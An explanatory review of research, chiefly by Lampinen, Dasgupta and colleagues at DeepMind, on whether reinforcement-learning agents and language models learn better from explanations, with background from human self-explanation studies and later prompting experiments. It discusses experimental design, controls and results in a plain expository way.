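# Ishita Dasgupta and coauthors on whether language models learn from explanations

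## What is an explanation, and why might one help a machine learn?

In machine learning, learning from explanations means learning from statements of why an answer is right, as well as from the answer itself. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published two studies of the idea and found in both that explanations can help. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, by Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), concerned agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. The team trained agents to predict explanations while learning a task, and presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning. *Can language models learn from explanations in context?*, by Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, concerned language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. According to Lampinen's list of publications,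 it appeared in the 2022 Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume to a large conference on language processing.

Andrew Lampinen, then at DeepMind, is the first author of both papers. Lampinen has a doctorate in cognitive psychology and describes a particular interest in language, "especially explanations", as a signal that systems can learn from. Ishita Dasgupta is the third of eleven authors on the first paper and the second author on the other, so credit for the findings belongs to the teams. Dasgupta earned a physics PhD at Harvard, then worked in psychology and computer science at Princeton before joining DeepMind. Dasgupta uses machine learning to model human reasoning, and the methods of cognitive science to study AI systems whose workings are opaque.

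### What counts as an explanation

Lampinen and colleagues define an explanation in *Tell me why!* as a string of words that relates a situation, the agent's behaviour and the abstract structure of the task. Suppose an agent has just turned on an oven. "Turning on the oven heats it up, to prepare for baking" is an explanation because it connects the act to its effect and the effect to a goal. "The oven is silver" is also true, but it would be an explanation only if the colour mattered, for example if the task were to find the silver appliance. Whether a sentence is an explanation therefore depends on how it relates to the task, and an explanation need not contain the word "because".

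Lampinen and colleagues define explanation broadly and admit that the category's edges are vague. They count plain descriptions of an object's properties as explanations, provided that the properties bear on the task. Their reason is that nobody can describe an object completely, so people tend to mention the features that matter for the purpose, and these are much the same features an explanation would name. The category also overlaps with wordless signals. Earlier researchers had trained networks to predict labels that encode part of a task's hidden structure, and Lampinen and colleagues think such non-verbal predictions could probably serve the same purpose as explanations.

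Such a broad definition of explanation makes the results harder to interpret. If an agent learns faster after practice at producing "this one is green", a sceptic can argue that it benefited only from labels on the relevant features, not from an explanation of why. Answering this objection requires a comparison with sentences that name the same features but are unrelated to what the agent is doing.

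### What explanations do for people

When a forest burns down, people blame an unattended campfire and don't mention the oxygen, though the fire needed both. Lombrozo and Carey (2006), in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, use this example to illustrate a hypothesis they call Explanation for Export, which holds that explanations serve to pick out the causes that will be useful for prediction and intervention in new cases. The campfire is more useful in this way because campfires are present only sometimes and people can put them out, while oxygen is there whether or not the forest burns.

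Lombrozo and Carey's evidence concerns explanations by purpose, such as "we have hearts because they pump blood". In the fourth of their five experiments, 72 people at Harvard read about an imaginary genetic engineer. In one version, Fred sells weed-eating gophers, and his customers prefer those with pointy claws because such claws damage the roots of weeds. Fred doesn't know why pointy claws sell, but he sees that they do and gives them to every gopher. Half of the participants read a single story, and 58% of them accepted an explanation by purpose, for example that the gophers have pointy claws "because the pointy claws damage weed roots". The other half first read two similar stories, such as ones in which Fred settled on a high metabolism and then on large noses in the same way, and 81% of them accepted the explanation by purpose. The final story was the same for both groups, but to the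 second group it looked like an instance of a pattern. Acceptance did not rise when Lombrozo and Carey repeated stories in which the useful feature had come about by accident, so hearing about functions several times does not by itself explain the effect.

This is good evidence about which explanations people accept, but the experiment did not test whether anybody learns more from them. Lombrozo and Carey propose extending their findings from explanations by purpose to explanations in general, and they acknowledge that this goes beyond the data.

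The classic evidence on explanation and learning is about explaining things to oneself. In 1989 Michelene Chi and coworkers watched eight college students study worked physics examples. The four who later solved more problems had volunteered about 15 explanations per example, compared with fewer than 3 for the other four. But better students might simply explain more, so in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) asked students to explain and measured whether it helped.

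Chi and colleagues had 14 eighth-graders read a 101-sentence passage on the human circulatory system and say what each sentence meant after reading it. At 22 places, the experimenter also asked what a component, such as the atrium, is for. Ten other students from the same school read the passage twice without prompting. From the test before the reading to the test after it, scores rose by 32 percentage points in the prompted group and 22 in the unprompted group. On the harder questions, which asked about things the passage did not state, such as why the pulmonary vein has no valve, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. Chi and colleagues also used what each student said and drew to work out how that student thought blood flows. Eight of the 14 prompted students finished with the most accurate model, in which blood makes one loop through the lungs and another through the body. In the unprompted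 group, one student had this model from the start, and only two of the other nine finished with it.

One student, for example, read that the septum divides the heart lengthwise, and that one side pumps blood to the lungs and the other to the rest of the body. The student explained that "the septum is a divider so that the blood doesn't get mixed up", inferring the septum's purpose from the passage.

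The sample was small, with 24 children, all volunteers. Chi and colleagues meant the second reading to even out study time, but the prompted students still spent about twice as long on the text (2 hours 5 minutes on average, against 1 hour 6 minutes), so some of their advantage may be due to the extra time. But Lombrozo's 2024 review, *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, cites several other experiments in which prompts to explain improved learning, with the largest benefits on problems that went beyond the material studied.

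None of this shows that hearing an explanation works as well as producing one. Chi and colleagues mention a review of 19 studies of small groups learning mathematics or computer science. Students who gave elaborate explanations tended to achieve more, but receiving such explanations was seldom significantly linked to achievement. This may be partly because able students do more of the explaining. The distinction matters here because the two DeepMind studies differ in roughly the same way.

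### How an agent and a language model learn

Both kinds of program are neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs through a long series of calculations. The results depend on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes these numbers little by little so that the outputs improve.

An agent begins with no idea what to do. It receives an observation, such as an image of a room, takes an action, and occasionally gets a reward, which is only a number. Training adjusts its parameters so that actions that led to reward become more likely in similar situations. In the tasks of *Tell me why!*, the room holds four objects, and the agent earns a reward for picking the odd one out, such as the only green object among purple ones. But the green object also has a texture and a position, and the agent made many movements on its way there. Any of these could have earned the reward.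 Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem, and telling the agent that the object is the only green one removes much of it. In principle, the agent could learn the right rule without being told, given enough rewarded and unrewarded choices. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they asked whether agents learn the rule this way in practice.

A language model learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. After training, people can still get it to do something new without changing its parameters. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, give the example of a text that pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then breaks off after "goodbye". A capable model continues with the French for goodbye, although nothing in the text states that the task is translation. A text like this, with a few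 solved examples before the question, is called a few-shot prompt, and the ability to pick up the task from it is called in-context learning. The adaptation takes place in the network's activations, the temporary values it computes as it reads, so it is lost when the examples are removed.

Here too the examples are ambiguous. In an invented case, the two French pairs do not show whether the farewell should be the polite *au revoir* or the casual *salut*. A note after "bonjour" explaining that the speaker chose the polite form because she is addressing a stranger would settle it. Lampinen and colleagues make the general point that explanations can constrain what a model infers from ambiguous or difficult examples.

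### Something to predict, or something to read

In the main experiments of *Tell me why!*, the agents learn from explanations by trying to produce them. As an agent moves about, the software that runs the environment generates a sentence about the object in front of it or the choice it has just made. The agent has an extra output that tries to produce the same sentence, and training adjusts the parameters to bring the attempt closer to the real one, as well as to increase reward. The agent does not receive the sentence as input, and Lampinen and colleagues did not tell it to use explanations when it acts. But the output that produces sentences and the output that picks actions draw on the same internal memory, so if the network learns to detect which colour is unique in order to produce the sentence, it can also use that information to choose an action. The agent needs no explanations when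 it is tested.

The language models receive explanations as text in their prompts. According to a later account by Lampinen and colleagues, the second study added explanations after the answers in few-shot prompts, and this could improve performance more than instructions or other control texts did. This method doesn't change the model's parameters, and it requires a model that has already learned the language. The agents, by contrast, had to learn what the words meant while learning the task. This took many repetitions of similar sentences, whereas a person can learn from a single explanation.

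So predicting explanations only loosely resembles what Chi's students did, and reading them only loosely resembles listening to a teacher. The students had no answer key except the text itself, and about a quarter of their explanations were wrong, whereas the agents had a correct sentence to predict. In a review of learning without new input from the outside world, Lombrozo treats the agents as a "somewhat analogous" case of self-explanation. The analogy looks weakest on the matter of outside input, because the agents were given sentences that contained information about the task.

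The two routes are compatible, and Lampinen, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues used both in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023). They trained agents to imitate recordings of an expert, with explanations as an aid, and separately gave a 70-billion-parameter language model a few-shot prompt that included explanations. Since the agents learned by imitation, explanations can evidently be used in training without learning from reward.

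In the two 2022 studies, the researchers supply explanations of the task to help the system learn. A chatbot asked why it gave some answer will also produce something that looks like an explanation, but this is supposed to help people understand the model. It therefore also has to be faithful, which means reflecting how the model reached its answer. A fluent and plausible paragraph can completely fail to do this.

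The agents in *Tell me why!* produce sentences about their own choices. Each one is a prediction of the sentence the environment would provide after a similar choice. It may be correct about the objects in the room even if something else led the agent to its choice. Lampinen and colleagues suggest only that explanations from such agents might help people interpret what the agents do.

Chain of thought, in which a model writes out reasoning steps before its answer, is also easy to confuse with the explanations in the second study. Lombrozo illustrates it with a sum in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary example in a prompt gives only the answer, 11. A chain-of-thought example first works out that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 and 6 make 11. A model that follows this pattern writes its own steps for the next question and can use them to answer it. When the explanations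 in the examples come after the answers, the model would write its own explanation only after answering, so any improvement must come from what it read in the examples.

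## Do explanations help a system learn relations and causes?

To see why the odd-one-out tasks in *Tell me why!* are difficult, suppose a room holds these four objects, adapted from an example by Lampinen and colleagues:

| Object | Size | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | large | purple | pentagon | striped |
| B | small | green | pentagon | striped |
| C | small | purple | triangle | solid |
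| D | large | purple | triangle | solid |

The answer is B, the only green object. An agent that looked only at A, B and C couldn't know this, because A would seem to be the only large object, B the only green one, and C the only triangle and the only solid one. D rules out A and C, because it is large like A and a solid triangle like C. The agent therefore has to compare all four objects along every dimension (size, colour and so on). Memorising that green was the answer wouldn't help in later episodes, since green may be the odd colour in one episode and the common one in the next.

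The environment provides two types of explanation during training. A property explanation comes before the choice, when the agent is close to an object, and lists that object's properties. For B it would be "this is a small green striped pentagon". A reward explanation comes after the choice. If the agent picked B, it would be "correct because it is uniquely green". If the agent picked A, it would be "Incorrect, other objects are large, purple, striped, or pentagons", as Lampinen and colleagues word it in their slides.

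Lampinen and colleagues built 2D and 3D versions of the task. In the 2D version, the agent sees the whole of a small grid from above and chooses an object by walking onto it. The objects differ in colour, texture, shape and position. In the 3D version, the objects differ in size instead of shape, and the agent sees only what is in front of it, so it often has to compare objects from memory.

### The training loss and the main results

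Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how badly the network is doing. For these agents it is essentially:

total loss = reinforcement-learning loss + *w* × explanation loss

The reinforcement-learning loss is standard, and the explanation loss is a cross-entropy. At each place in the sentence, the network gives every word in its vocabulary a probability. The loss is the sum of −log *p* over the sentence, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct word. A probability near 1 adds almost nothing, a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. The team set the weight *w* to 0.033 in the basic tasks and 0.2 in the experimentation task described below, so that the two parts would be roughly similar in size early in training.

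Agents picked the right object 91.3% of the time in 2D and 92.7% in 3D with explanations, compared with 61.9% and 29.5% without them. Guessing would give 25%.

The 61.9% is an average over very uneven performance. Agents without explanations solved the 2D task when the odd object stood out by its position, partly solved it for colour, and hardly learned shape or texture. When Lampinen and colleagues made position and colour the only dimensions that ever mattered, these agents learned as fast as the ones with explanations. So explanations helped with the features that a network tends to neglect when easier ones sometimes lead to the right answer, but they didn't speed up learning in every case.

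The agents became good at predicting the sentences well before they mastered the task, as we would expect if the sentences taught the network to detect features that it then used to choose.

### When reward cannot tell features apart

Lampinen and colleagues also ran an experiment with confounded features, meaning features that always occur together. In every training episode, one object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, and the other three objects matched each other in all of these. An agent could earn full reward by attending to any of the three features, so reward alone could not show which one mattered.

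The team trained four groups of agents. One got no explanations, and each of the others got explanations that mentioned only colour, only shape or only texture. The rewards were the same for all four groups. In the test, the odd features no longer appeared together, so one object had the odd colour, another the odd shape and a third the odd texture, while the fourth was ordinary in every way.

| Training | Chose odd colour | Chose odd shape | Chose odd texture |
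|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 55.4% | 24.2% | 15.4% |
| Colour explanations | 95.5% | | |
| Shape explanations | | 87.5% | |
| Texture explanations | | | 86.2% |

Without explanations, the agents favoured colour, the easiest of the three features for the network. Agents given explanations followed whichever feature they had learned to explain, even texture, which they otherwise chose less often than chance.

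This is probably the most striking result in the paper, because the explanations taught the agents something that reward alone would not have. But it also means the agents' behaviour depended on whoever chose the explanations. Nothing in the training episodes made shape a better answer than texture, so an explanation that picked out the wrong feature would presumably have steered the agents just as well.

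### Learning to experiment

If a learner can act, it can also separate causes by changing one thing and seeing what happens. To test whether agents could learn to do this, Lampinen and colleagues gave them what they call a magic wand.

Each episode has four trials and one correct dimension. If that dimension is shape, the agent earns reward only by choosing an object with a unique shape. The correct dimension changes from one episode to the next, and the agent cannot see which it is. In each of the first three trials, the agent can use the wand once to change the colour, shape or texture of a nearby object. It has to use the wand because no object is unique at first.

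On the easy levels, all four objects start alike. The agent might turn one from purple to green and pick it up. If there is no reward, colour is not the correct dimension, and the agent can try shape on the next trial. On the hard levels, the features come in pairs, for example two red objects and two blue ones. If the agent turns a red object blue, three objects are now blue and the remaining red one is the odd one out, so the agent has to pick up the red one to test colour.

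On the fourth trial the wand stops working. One object is unique in colour, another in shape and another in texture, and the agent must rely on what it learned earlier to choose the right one. A correct choice earns 10 points, compared with 1 in the earlier trials, so the agent benefits from using those trials to learn which feature matters.

Agents trained with explanations chose correctly 96.9% of the time on the easy levels and 90.5% on the hard ones. Agents trained without them scored 24.0% and 24.6%, no better than guessing among four objects. The agents trained with explanations had learned a procedure for finding a cause that they could carry out at test using only their own actions and rewards.

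### What the controls rule out

Neither additional training signal in general nor practice at producing structured text accounts for the benefit of explanations. The 2D agents without explanations were already learning to reconstruct the image in front of them, which gives far more information per step than a short sentence, but this was not enough. Agents with explanations did well even after the team removed the reconstruction task. Predicting random sentences, unconnected to the objects in the room, didn't help in any of the experiments.

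Alternatively, the agents may only have needed to learn what colours and shapes are. Lampinen and colleagues tried teaching this directly. In half of the episodes, they gave the agent a word such as "red" and rewarded it for going to the red object. Agents trained this way did no better on the odd-one-out task than agents trained without explanations.

In the comparison that matters most for the sceptic's point about labels, agents were trained with sentences that were true of the room but unrelated to what they were doing. On about 10% of steps, the agent had to predict an explanation chosen at random from those possible in that episode. In the basic 2D task, these agents eventually did about as well as those given proper explanations, but they learned much more slowly. In the experimentation task they learned nothing. The sceptic is therefore partly right about the simple task, where naming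 the features is eventually almost enough, but in the harder task the sentence has to be about what the agent has just done.

Giving agents the explanations as input did not help either. It lowered their performance when they also had to predict those explanations, presumably because they could copy the input without learning anything about the task.

*Tell me why!* used two to five training runs per condition. The small number of runs hardly matters for the main results. In 3D, for instance, scores varied by about one percentage point between runs, while the gap between conditions was 63 points. But the property lessons and the comparisons between types of explanation had only two runs per condition, so small differences there mean little.

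The explanations are a more serious limitation. Software generated them from fixed templates that always listed the properties in the same order, and they were always true. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that people could annotate recordings of an agent's behaviour instead, but they did not test whether agents would benefit as much from explanations that vary in wording, leave things out or are sometimes wrong.

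### Did the explanations give away the answer?

In the experimentation task, the reward explanations named the hidden dimension, as in "incorrect, the dimension is shape, and other objects are squares". One might object that the agents succeeded because their training signal contained the answer.

The agents had to predict the explanation and were not shown it as input, so they had to work out the dimension from their own actions and rewards, as they must to win the final trial. But this makes explanation prediction look like a version of an older technique with sentences added. In *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019) had trained agents to predict a description of the hidden task, such as the location of a goal, from their experience so far. This improved learning without using sentences. The designers know the task during training, and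 the agent doesn't need the description at test. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists this approach as "task inference with privileged information".

The controls only partly answer the objection. On the hard levels, agents that predicted only property explanations, which don't name the correct dimension, failed to learn. Agents that predicted only reward explanations made progress, though less than agents that predicted both. This is what one would expect if the benefit came from naming the dimension.

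However, the sentences unrelated to behaviour came from the full set possible in the episode. They presumably included reward explanations naming the correct dimension, yet these agents learned nothing, so it was not enough for the answer to appear somewhere in the training signal. But the sentences also arrived at random moments, often before the agent could have worked out the dimension, and they may have failed just because they were so hard to predict. Lampinen and colleagues did not include a cleaner control in which agents predict the single word "shape" straight after the reward.

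They point out that predictions of hidden task structure don't necessarily connect the details of a situation to the principle behind it, as human explanations do. But they also accept that wordless predictions could probably serve the same purpose, which is a large concession. The objection is weaker for the basic tasks, where agents learned from property explanations alone, even though these explanations don't identify which dimension matters.

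More recently, Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, had agents predict a five-line description of their situation: where they are, what the goal is, what the next subgoal is, whether the last action brought them closer, and what they are carrying. They ran 60 grid-world tasks, with ten training runs for each configuration. On the 15 tasks of medium difficulty, agents with this extra prediction always did better than agents trained with reward alone. On the hard tasks, they did better in 40% of cases, and neither group solved the rest. Neither group solved the hardest tasks.

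When Nasir and colleagues cut the description down to the goal and subgoal, the benefit mostly disappeared in the tasks they examined. Predicting only position and the effect of the last action worked well. This may be only weak evidence that explanations help by responding to behaviour rather than by naming the hidden task, because the agents seem to have trained on one task at a time. If so, the goal line never changed, and an agent could learn to predict it without learning anything about the task. In the wand experiment, the correct dimension varied from episode to episode, so predicting it required inference.

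### Learning to experiment from someone else's experiments

The agents in *Tell me why!* learned by acting, whereas language models mostly learn passively, from records of what other people did. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen and colleagues argue that passive learning need not be limited to correlations, contrary to a common argument. A record of experiments contains interventions even for a learner that only reads it, so the learner might acquire the strategy of experimenting and use it later when it can act.

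Systems do not always need explanations to learn about causes. In the simplest setting, an agent saw the values of five variables, some of which influenced others, and the pattern of influence changed in every episode. Without any explanations, it learned to imitate an expert that changed each variable in turn and then used the results to make one variable as large as possible. The variable D never affected E in the training data but was the main influence on E at test. The agent discovered this through its own interventions and earned close to the best possible reward. However, it needed varied training data. The data covered 1,277 causal structures, and when the team cut this to 195, the agent performed poorly on new structures.

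The wand task is harder because the agent has to extract the relevant variables from an image and compare objects to find what is unique. The team wrote an expert program that tried colour, shape and texture in order and stayed with whichever earned reward. Explanations again made a large difference. Agents that imitated the program while predicting explanations learned the task and handled unfamiliar combinations of features, while agents that only imitated it learned much less well. Lampinen and colleagues also repeated the confounding experiment with imitation, and the agents again followed the feature their explanations had mentioned. Together with the five-variable result, the wand results suggest that explanations help most when the hard part is finding the right variables.

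The team turned the wand task into text for a language model, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which had no training beyond next-word prediction. A typical episode begins with three identical white striped squares. The player turns one pink, chooses it and gets no reward, which is followed by an explanation that the rewarding dimension must not be colour. After two more experiments, the episode ends with three different objects, a line of reasoning to identify which one is unique in the rewarding dimension, and the final choice.

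Chinchilla saw four complete episodes of this kind and then played a new one. The correct dimension in the four examples was always one of two, such as colour or shape, and in the new episode it was the third, texture. The model chose its experiments and final object from lists of options, and wrote its own explanations and reasoning where the examples had them.

When the examples included explanations and reasoning, Chinchilla could generalise to the dimension that had never been the correct one before. Without them, it had some success on the two familiar dimensions but failed on the new one. Either explanations or reasoning alone helped substantially, and the combination was the most reliable. A detailed instruction at the start of each episode may also have helped somewhat. When the team added an unexpected fourth object to the final trial, the model did a little worse but stayed far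 above the 25% expected from guessing.

The complaint about giving away the answer doesn't apply here, because the explanations in the examples never named the new dimension as the correct one, and Chinchilla wrote those in the test episode itself. But the test combines two possible benefits, reading explanations in the examples and being able to refer back to conclusions the model wrote down as it went along.

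The test conditions were also favourable, because for each held-out dimension the team sampled ten candidate sets of examples, tried each on 20 episodes with the familiar dimensions, and kept the best. If the expert in the examples stopped experimenting once it had found the answer, performance dropped, drastically so when texture was the new dimension. Texture came last in the expert's order, so in those examples the model never saw the expert try it or saw more than one experiment fail in an episode. In a December 2023 interview for the Causal Bandits Podcast, Lampinen said that language models can discover new causal structures in certain cases, particularly with explanations in the prompt, but may rely more on correlations in most of their everyday use.

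Later models need less help. In *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024) asked models that had not been trained for the task to find out which colour or shape earned a reward. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 matched the best possible strategy or came very close. This task is easier than the wand task because the reward depends on an object's own features, not on how it compares with the others. In a harder game, where models had to work out hidden rules over many trials, they struggled to improve until Sawyer and colleagues prompted them to summarise their observations at regular intervals. These summaries resemble the explanations that Chinchilla wrote after each trial.

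In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) had models and people work out which two of four objects switch on a machine, and whether it needs both or just one. OpenAI's GPT-5 got everything right in 22 of 24 trials when the machine needed both objects and in all 24 when one was enough. Among the human participants, 34 of 51 got everything right when both were needed, and 48 of 51 when one was enough. In the same two conditions, DeepSeek's reasoning model succeeded in 8 and 24 of 24 trials, and the company's ordinary chat model in 1 and 11. Strong models can evidently run experiments this simple without the worked explanations that Chinchilla needed, though the gap between the two DeepSeek models suggests that writing out the reasoning may still help.

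## Do explanations in a prompt help a language model?

Explanations given as input did not help the agents in *Tell me why!*, but explanations in a prompt are more likely to help a language model because it can already process language. In *Can language models learn from explanations in context?*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues tested this on 40 varied, difficult language tasks. According to Synced's news article on the paper, *DeepMind Study Shows That Language Models Can Learn From Explanations in Context*, the team annotated examples from the tasks with explanations. They then compared prompts with and without these explanations on models of 1 billion to 280 billion parameters.

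The explanations came after the answers in the examples, as Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, point out. To get a model's answer to a new question, Lampinen and colleagues calculated how likely the model was to produce each answer option and took the likeliest as its choice:

choice = the option *a* with the highest P(*a* | prompt, question)

A model therefore could not lose marks for wording its answer oddly. It also had no chance to write out any reasoning first.

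### An invented example and its controls

Suppose an example in the prompt reads: "The bread stayed in the oven two hours too long. Did Mara serve it to her guests?" The prompt lists the options "probably" and "probably not" and gives "probably not" as the answer. This example and the four texts below are made up, but they follow the study's design. Each text could come after the answer.

| Type of text | Text after the answer |
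|---|---|
| Explanation | Bread burns if it bakes two hours too long, and people rarely serve burnt bread. |
| Scrambled explanation | Rarely long burnt and it two bread serve if too people bakes bread hours burns. |
| True but not explanatory | Bread contains flour and water, and people in many countries eat it every day. |
| Explanation of another item | A phone with a flat battery cannot ring, so Tom probably missed the call. |

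Without the explanation, a model might rely only on what the text states, and the text doesn't state whether Mara served the bread. The explanation shows that the task calls for inferring the answer from everyday knowledge.

The scrambled explanation has the same words and length as the real one. If the real one works better, the benefit can't come just from seeing words like "burnt" or from having a longer prompt. Length is worth controlling for. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) compared few-shot prompts with random text and found that prompt length accounted for 79% of the change in internal representations in the model that examples harmed most.

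The sentence about flour is fluent, true and on topic, so it controls for the benefit of reading any sensible sentence about bread. The sentence about the phone is a real explanation of something else, so it tests whether the style of an explanation is enough or the explanation has to fit its example.

Comparing these conditions fairly takes some statistical care, partly because some tasks and questions are much harder than others. A model's answers to 100 questions under one prompt are also not 100 independent tests of that prompt, because a lucky choice of examples can raise all the scores together. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, cite earlier work in which just reordering the examples moved the accuracy of GPT-3, an OpenAI model, between 54.3% and 93.4% on one task.

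Lampinen and colleagues therefore used a multilevel (or hierarchical) statistical model. If *p* is the chance of a correct answer, a simplified version would be:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = task + question + prompt + effect of the explanation

The terms for task, question and prompt absorb differences in difficulty and luck, so that they don't pass for an effect of the explanations.

### A reliable gain, but a small one

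Even untuned explanations improved the performance of large models and beat the matched controls. The team could get larger gains by using a small validation set, a few extra solved questions for trying out prompts, to tune or select the explanations. Synced reports that this worked especially well only for the largest models. Wei, Tay and colleagues list the use of explanations in prompts as an ability that emerges at 280 billion parameters, meaning that it did not improve the performance of smaller models.

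The advantage over the controls is good evidence that a large model uses the connection between an explanation and its example, but it may have little practical value. Zhou, Zhang and Tan (2023) describe it in *FLamE* as "only a marginal improvement". The ability can still be called emergent, because emergence concerns the model size at which a gain appears, not how large the gain is.

Zhou and colleagues also show why the scrambled control matters. They had GPT-3 write an explanation for every possible answer to a question, and trained a smaller model to choose an answer using these explanations. On e-SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, this method reached 84.3% accuracy, compared with 78.6% for the best method without explanations. Yet most of the explanations did not justify the answer. When the team changed the explanations'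 nouns and verbs so that they no longer fitted the question, the smaller model still made the same predictions, because it was relying on phrases such as "not know", which tend to accompany one particular answer. A scrambled explanation keeps such words, so a model that relied only on them should do about as well with it.

### Reading an explanation and writing out the steps

With post-answer explanations, only the examples can improve the model's answer. With a chain of thought, the model's own steps can help too:

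explanation after the answer: P(answer | examples, question)

chain of thought: P(answer | examples, question, the model's own steps)

If a chain of thought improves the answers, we can't tell how much of the improvement is due to the examples and how much to the steps.

Wei, Wang and colleagues compared reasoning placed before and after the answer on GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems for schoolchildren. Chain-of-thought examples, which put the reasoning first, more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT model and Google's largest PaLM model. When the same reasoning came after the answer, performance was about the same as with ordinary examples. Prompting the model to write a row of dots before answering did not help either, so the benefit seems to require actual steps in words.

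Maths problems are a poor test of whether post-answer explanations help, so this result is weaker evidence against them than it looks. It is usually clear what a maths problem asks. The difficulty is in the working, and an explanation that follows the answer comes too late for that. An explanation like the one about Mara's bread is more likely to help when a model could misunderstand what counts as a right answer.

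Writing out steps can even interfere with learning from examples. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) found that performance improved substantially when the reasoning came before the examples instead of between the examples and the answer. The proposed reason is that long reasoning in between separates the answer from the examples it should follow.

### Mixed results on reading tasks

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tested explanations placed either before or after the answer. They used four models and three datasets (a synthetic one, AdvHotpot and e-SNLI), with 250 test questions per dataset. In the synthetic dataset, the model reads a list of facts about invented people and answers a question such as "Who hangs out with a student?" The explanation combines two of the facts, that Danielle is a student and that Mary hangs out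 with Danielle. AdvHotpot has questions that require information from two paragraphs, presented alongside misleading ones.

| Model | Dataset | No explanation | After the answer | Before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (175B) | Synthetic | 40.5% | 40.2% | 29.6% |
| | AdvHotpot | 49.7% | 43.3% | 52.6% |
| | e-SNLI | 44.0% | 43.4% | 39.3% |
| GPT-3 | Synthetic | 49.5% | 51.3% | 47.1% |
| | AdvHotpot | 49.1% | 48.7% | 54.1% |
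| | e-SNLI | 43.3% | 48.7% | 40.4% |
| InstructGPT | Synthetic | 54.8% | 53.6% | 58.5% |
| | AdvHotpot | 53.2% | 51.5% | 58.2% |
| | e-SNLI | 56.8% | 59.4% | 41.8% |
| text-davinci-002 | Synthetic | 72.0% | 81.1% | 86.9% |
| | AdvHotpot | 77.7% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| | e-SNLI | 69.1% | 69.4% | 75.6% |

Explanations placed after the answer, the arrangement closest to the DeepMind study's, raised accuracy in only five of the 12 comparisons, and the average gain across all 12 was 0.7 points. Many of the differences are too small to mean much, because scores often varied by several points with the choice of examples. Explanations placed before the answer helped text-davinci-002 on every dataset, but their effects on the other models varied widely, including a 15-point loss for InstructGPT on e-SNLI.

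Size alone can't explain this pattern. OPT has 175 billion parameters and lost 10.9 points on the synthetic questions when explanations came first, while text-davinci-002, probably a model of similar size, gained 14.9. Its training presumably made the difference. But OpenAI had not published how the model differed from InstructGPT, and Ye and Durrett hesitate to draw scientific conclusions from it.

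These results make it hard to predict whether explanations will help on a particular task, but they don't refute the DeepMind finding. They cover only three datasets, compared with DeepMind's 40 tasks, and an average gain across many tasks is compatible with losses on some of them.

Ye and Durrett also examined the models' own explanations. On the synthetic questions, 95.2% of InstructGPT's post-answer explanations supported its answer, but only 51.6% were true to the facts in the prompt. For text-davinci-002, the figures were 96.4% and 83.2%. In one case from AdvHotpot, InstructGPT answered that a manga series has 64 chapters and repeated this in its explanation. According to the text, that series has 24 chapters and a different title has 64.

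False explanations were still useful because they often came with wrong answers. The synthetic explanations are easy to check against the facts in the prompt. When Ye and Durrett rejected any answer with a false explanation and moved on to InstructGPT's next candidate, accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%.

### Stronger models need fewer worked examples

By 2025, many models wrote out their reasoning without examples to copy. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked whether worked examples still helped such models at mathematics in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They tested openly available models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series at up to 72 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step, and some also contained worked examples, usually eight.

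The apparent benefit of examples on GSM8K came largely from a scoring problem. The standard software took the last number in a response as the answer, and often misread responses when the prompt had no examples to show the format. Once Cheng and colleagues corrected this, strong models did as well or better without examples in most cases. Replacing half of the text in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference. Weak models such as Llama 3.2 1B and older ones such as Llama 2 7B still gained significantly from examples.

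Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore the examples, but one of their own results complicates this. Llama 3.1 8B made 183 errors on GSM8K without examples and 182 with them, but only 91 of the errors were the same. So the examples changed many individual answers while leaving the total almost unchanged, perhaps because almost any change to a prompt can change an answer when the model is close to choosing another.

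Worked examples can also lower a model's accuracy. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, solved 83.8% of GSM8K problems with no examples and at most 74.2% with human-written ones. Examples in the model's own style brought it back to 83.6%, which suggests that much of the drop came from imitating someone else's way of writing a solution. Human-written examples raised the score of the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B from 67.3% to as much as 80.3%, but simply starting its response with "Let's think step by step" raised it to 81.4%.

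The same pattern seems to appear outside mathematics. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested reasoning from general statements that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". Examples raised the accuracy of Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, by 25 points, but hardly changed the accuracy of most models that already did well.

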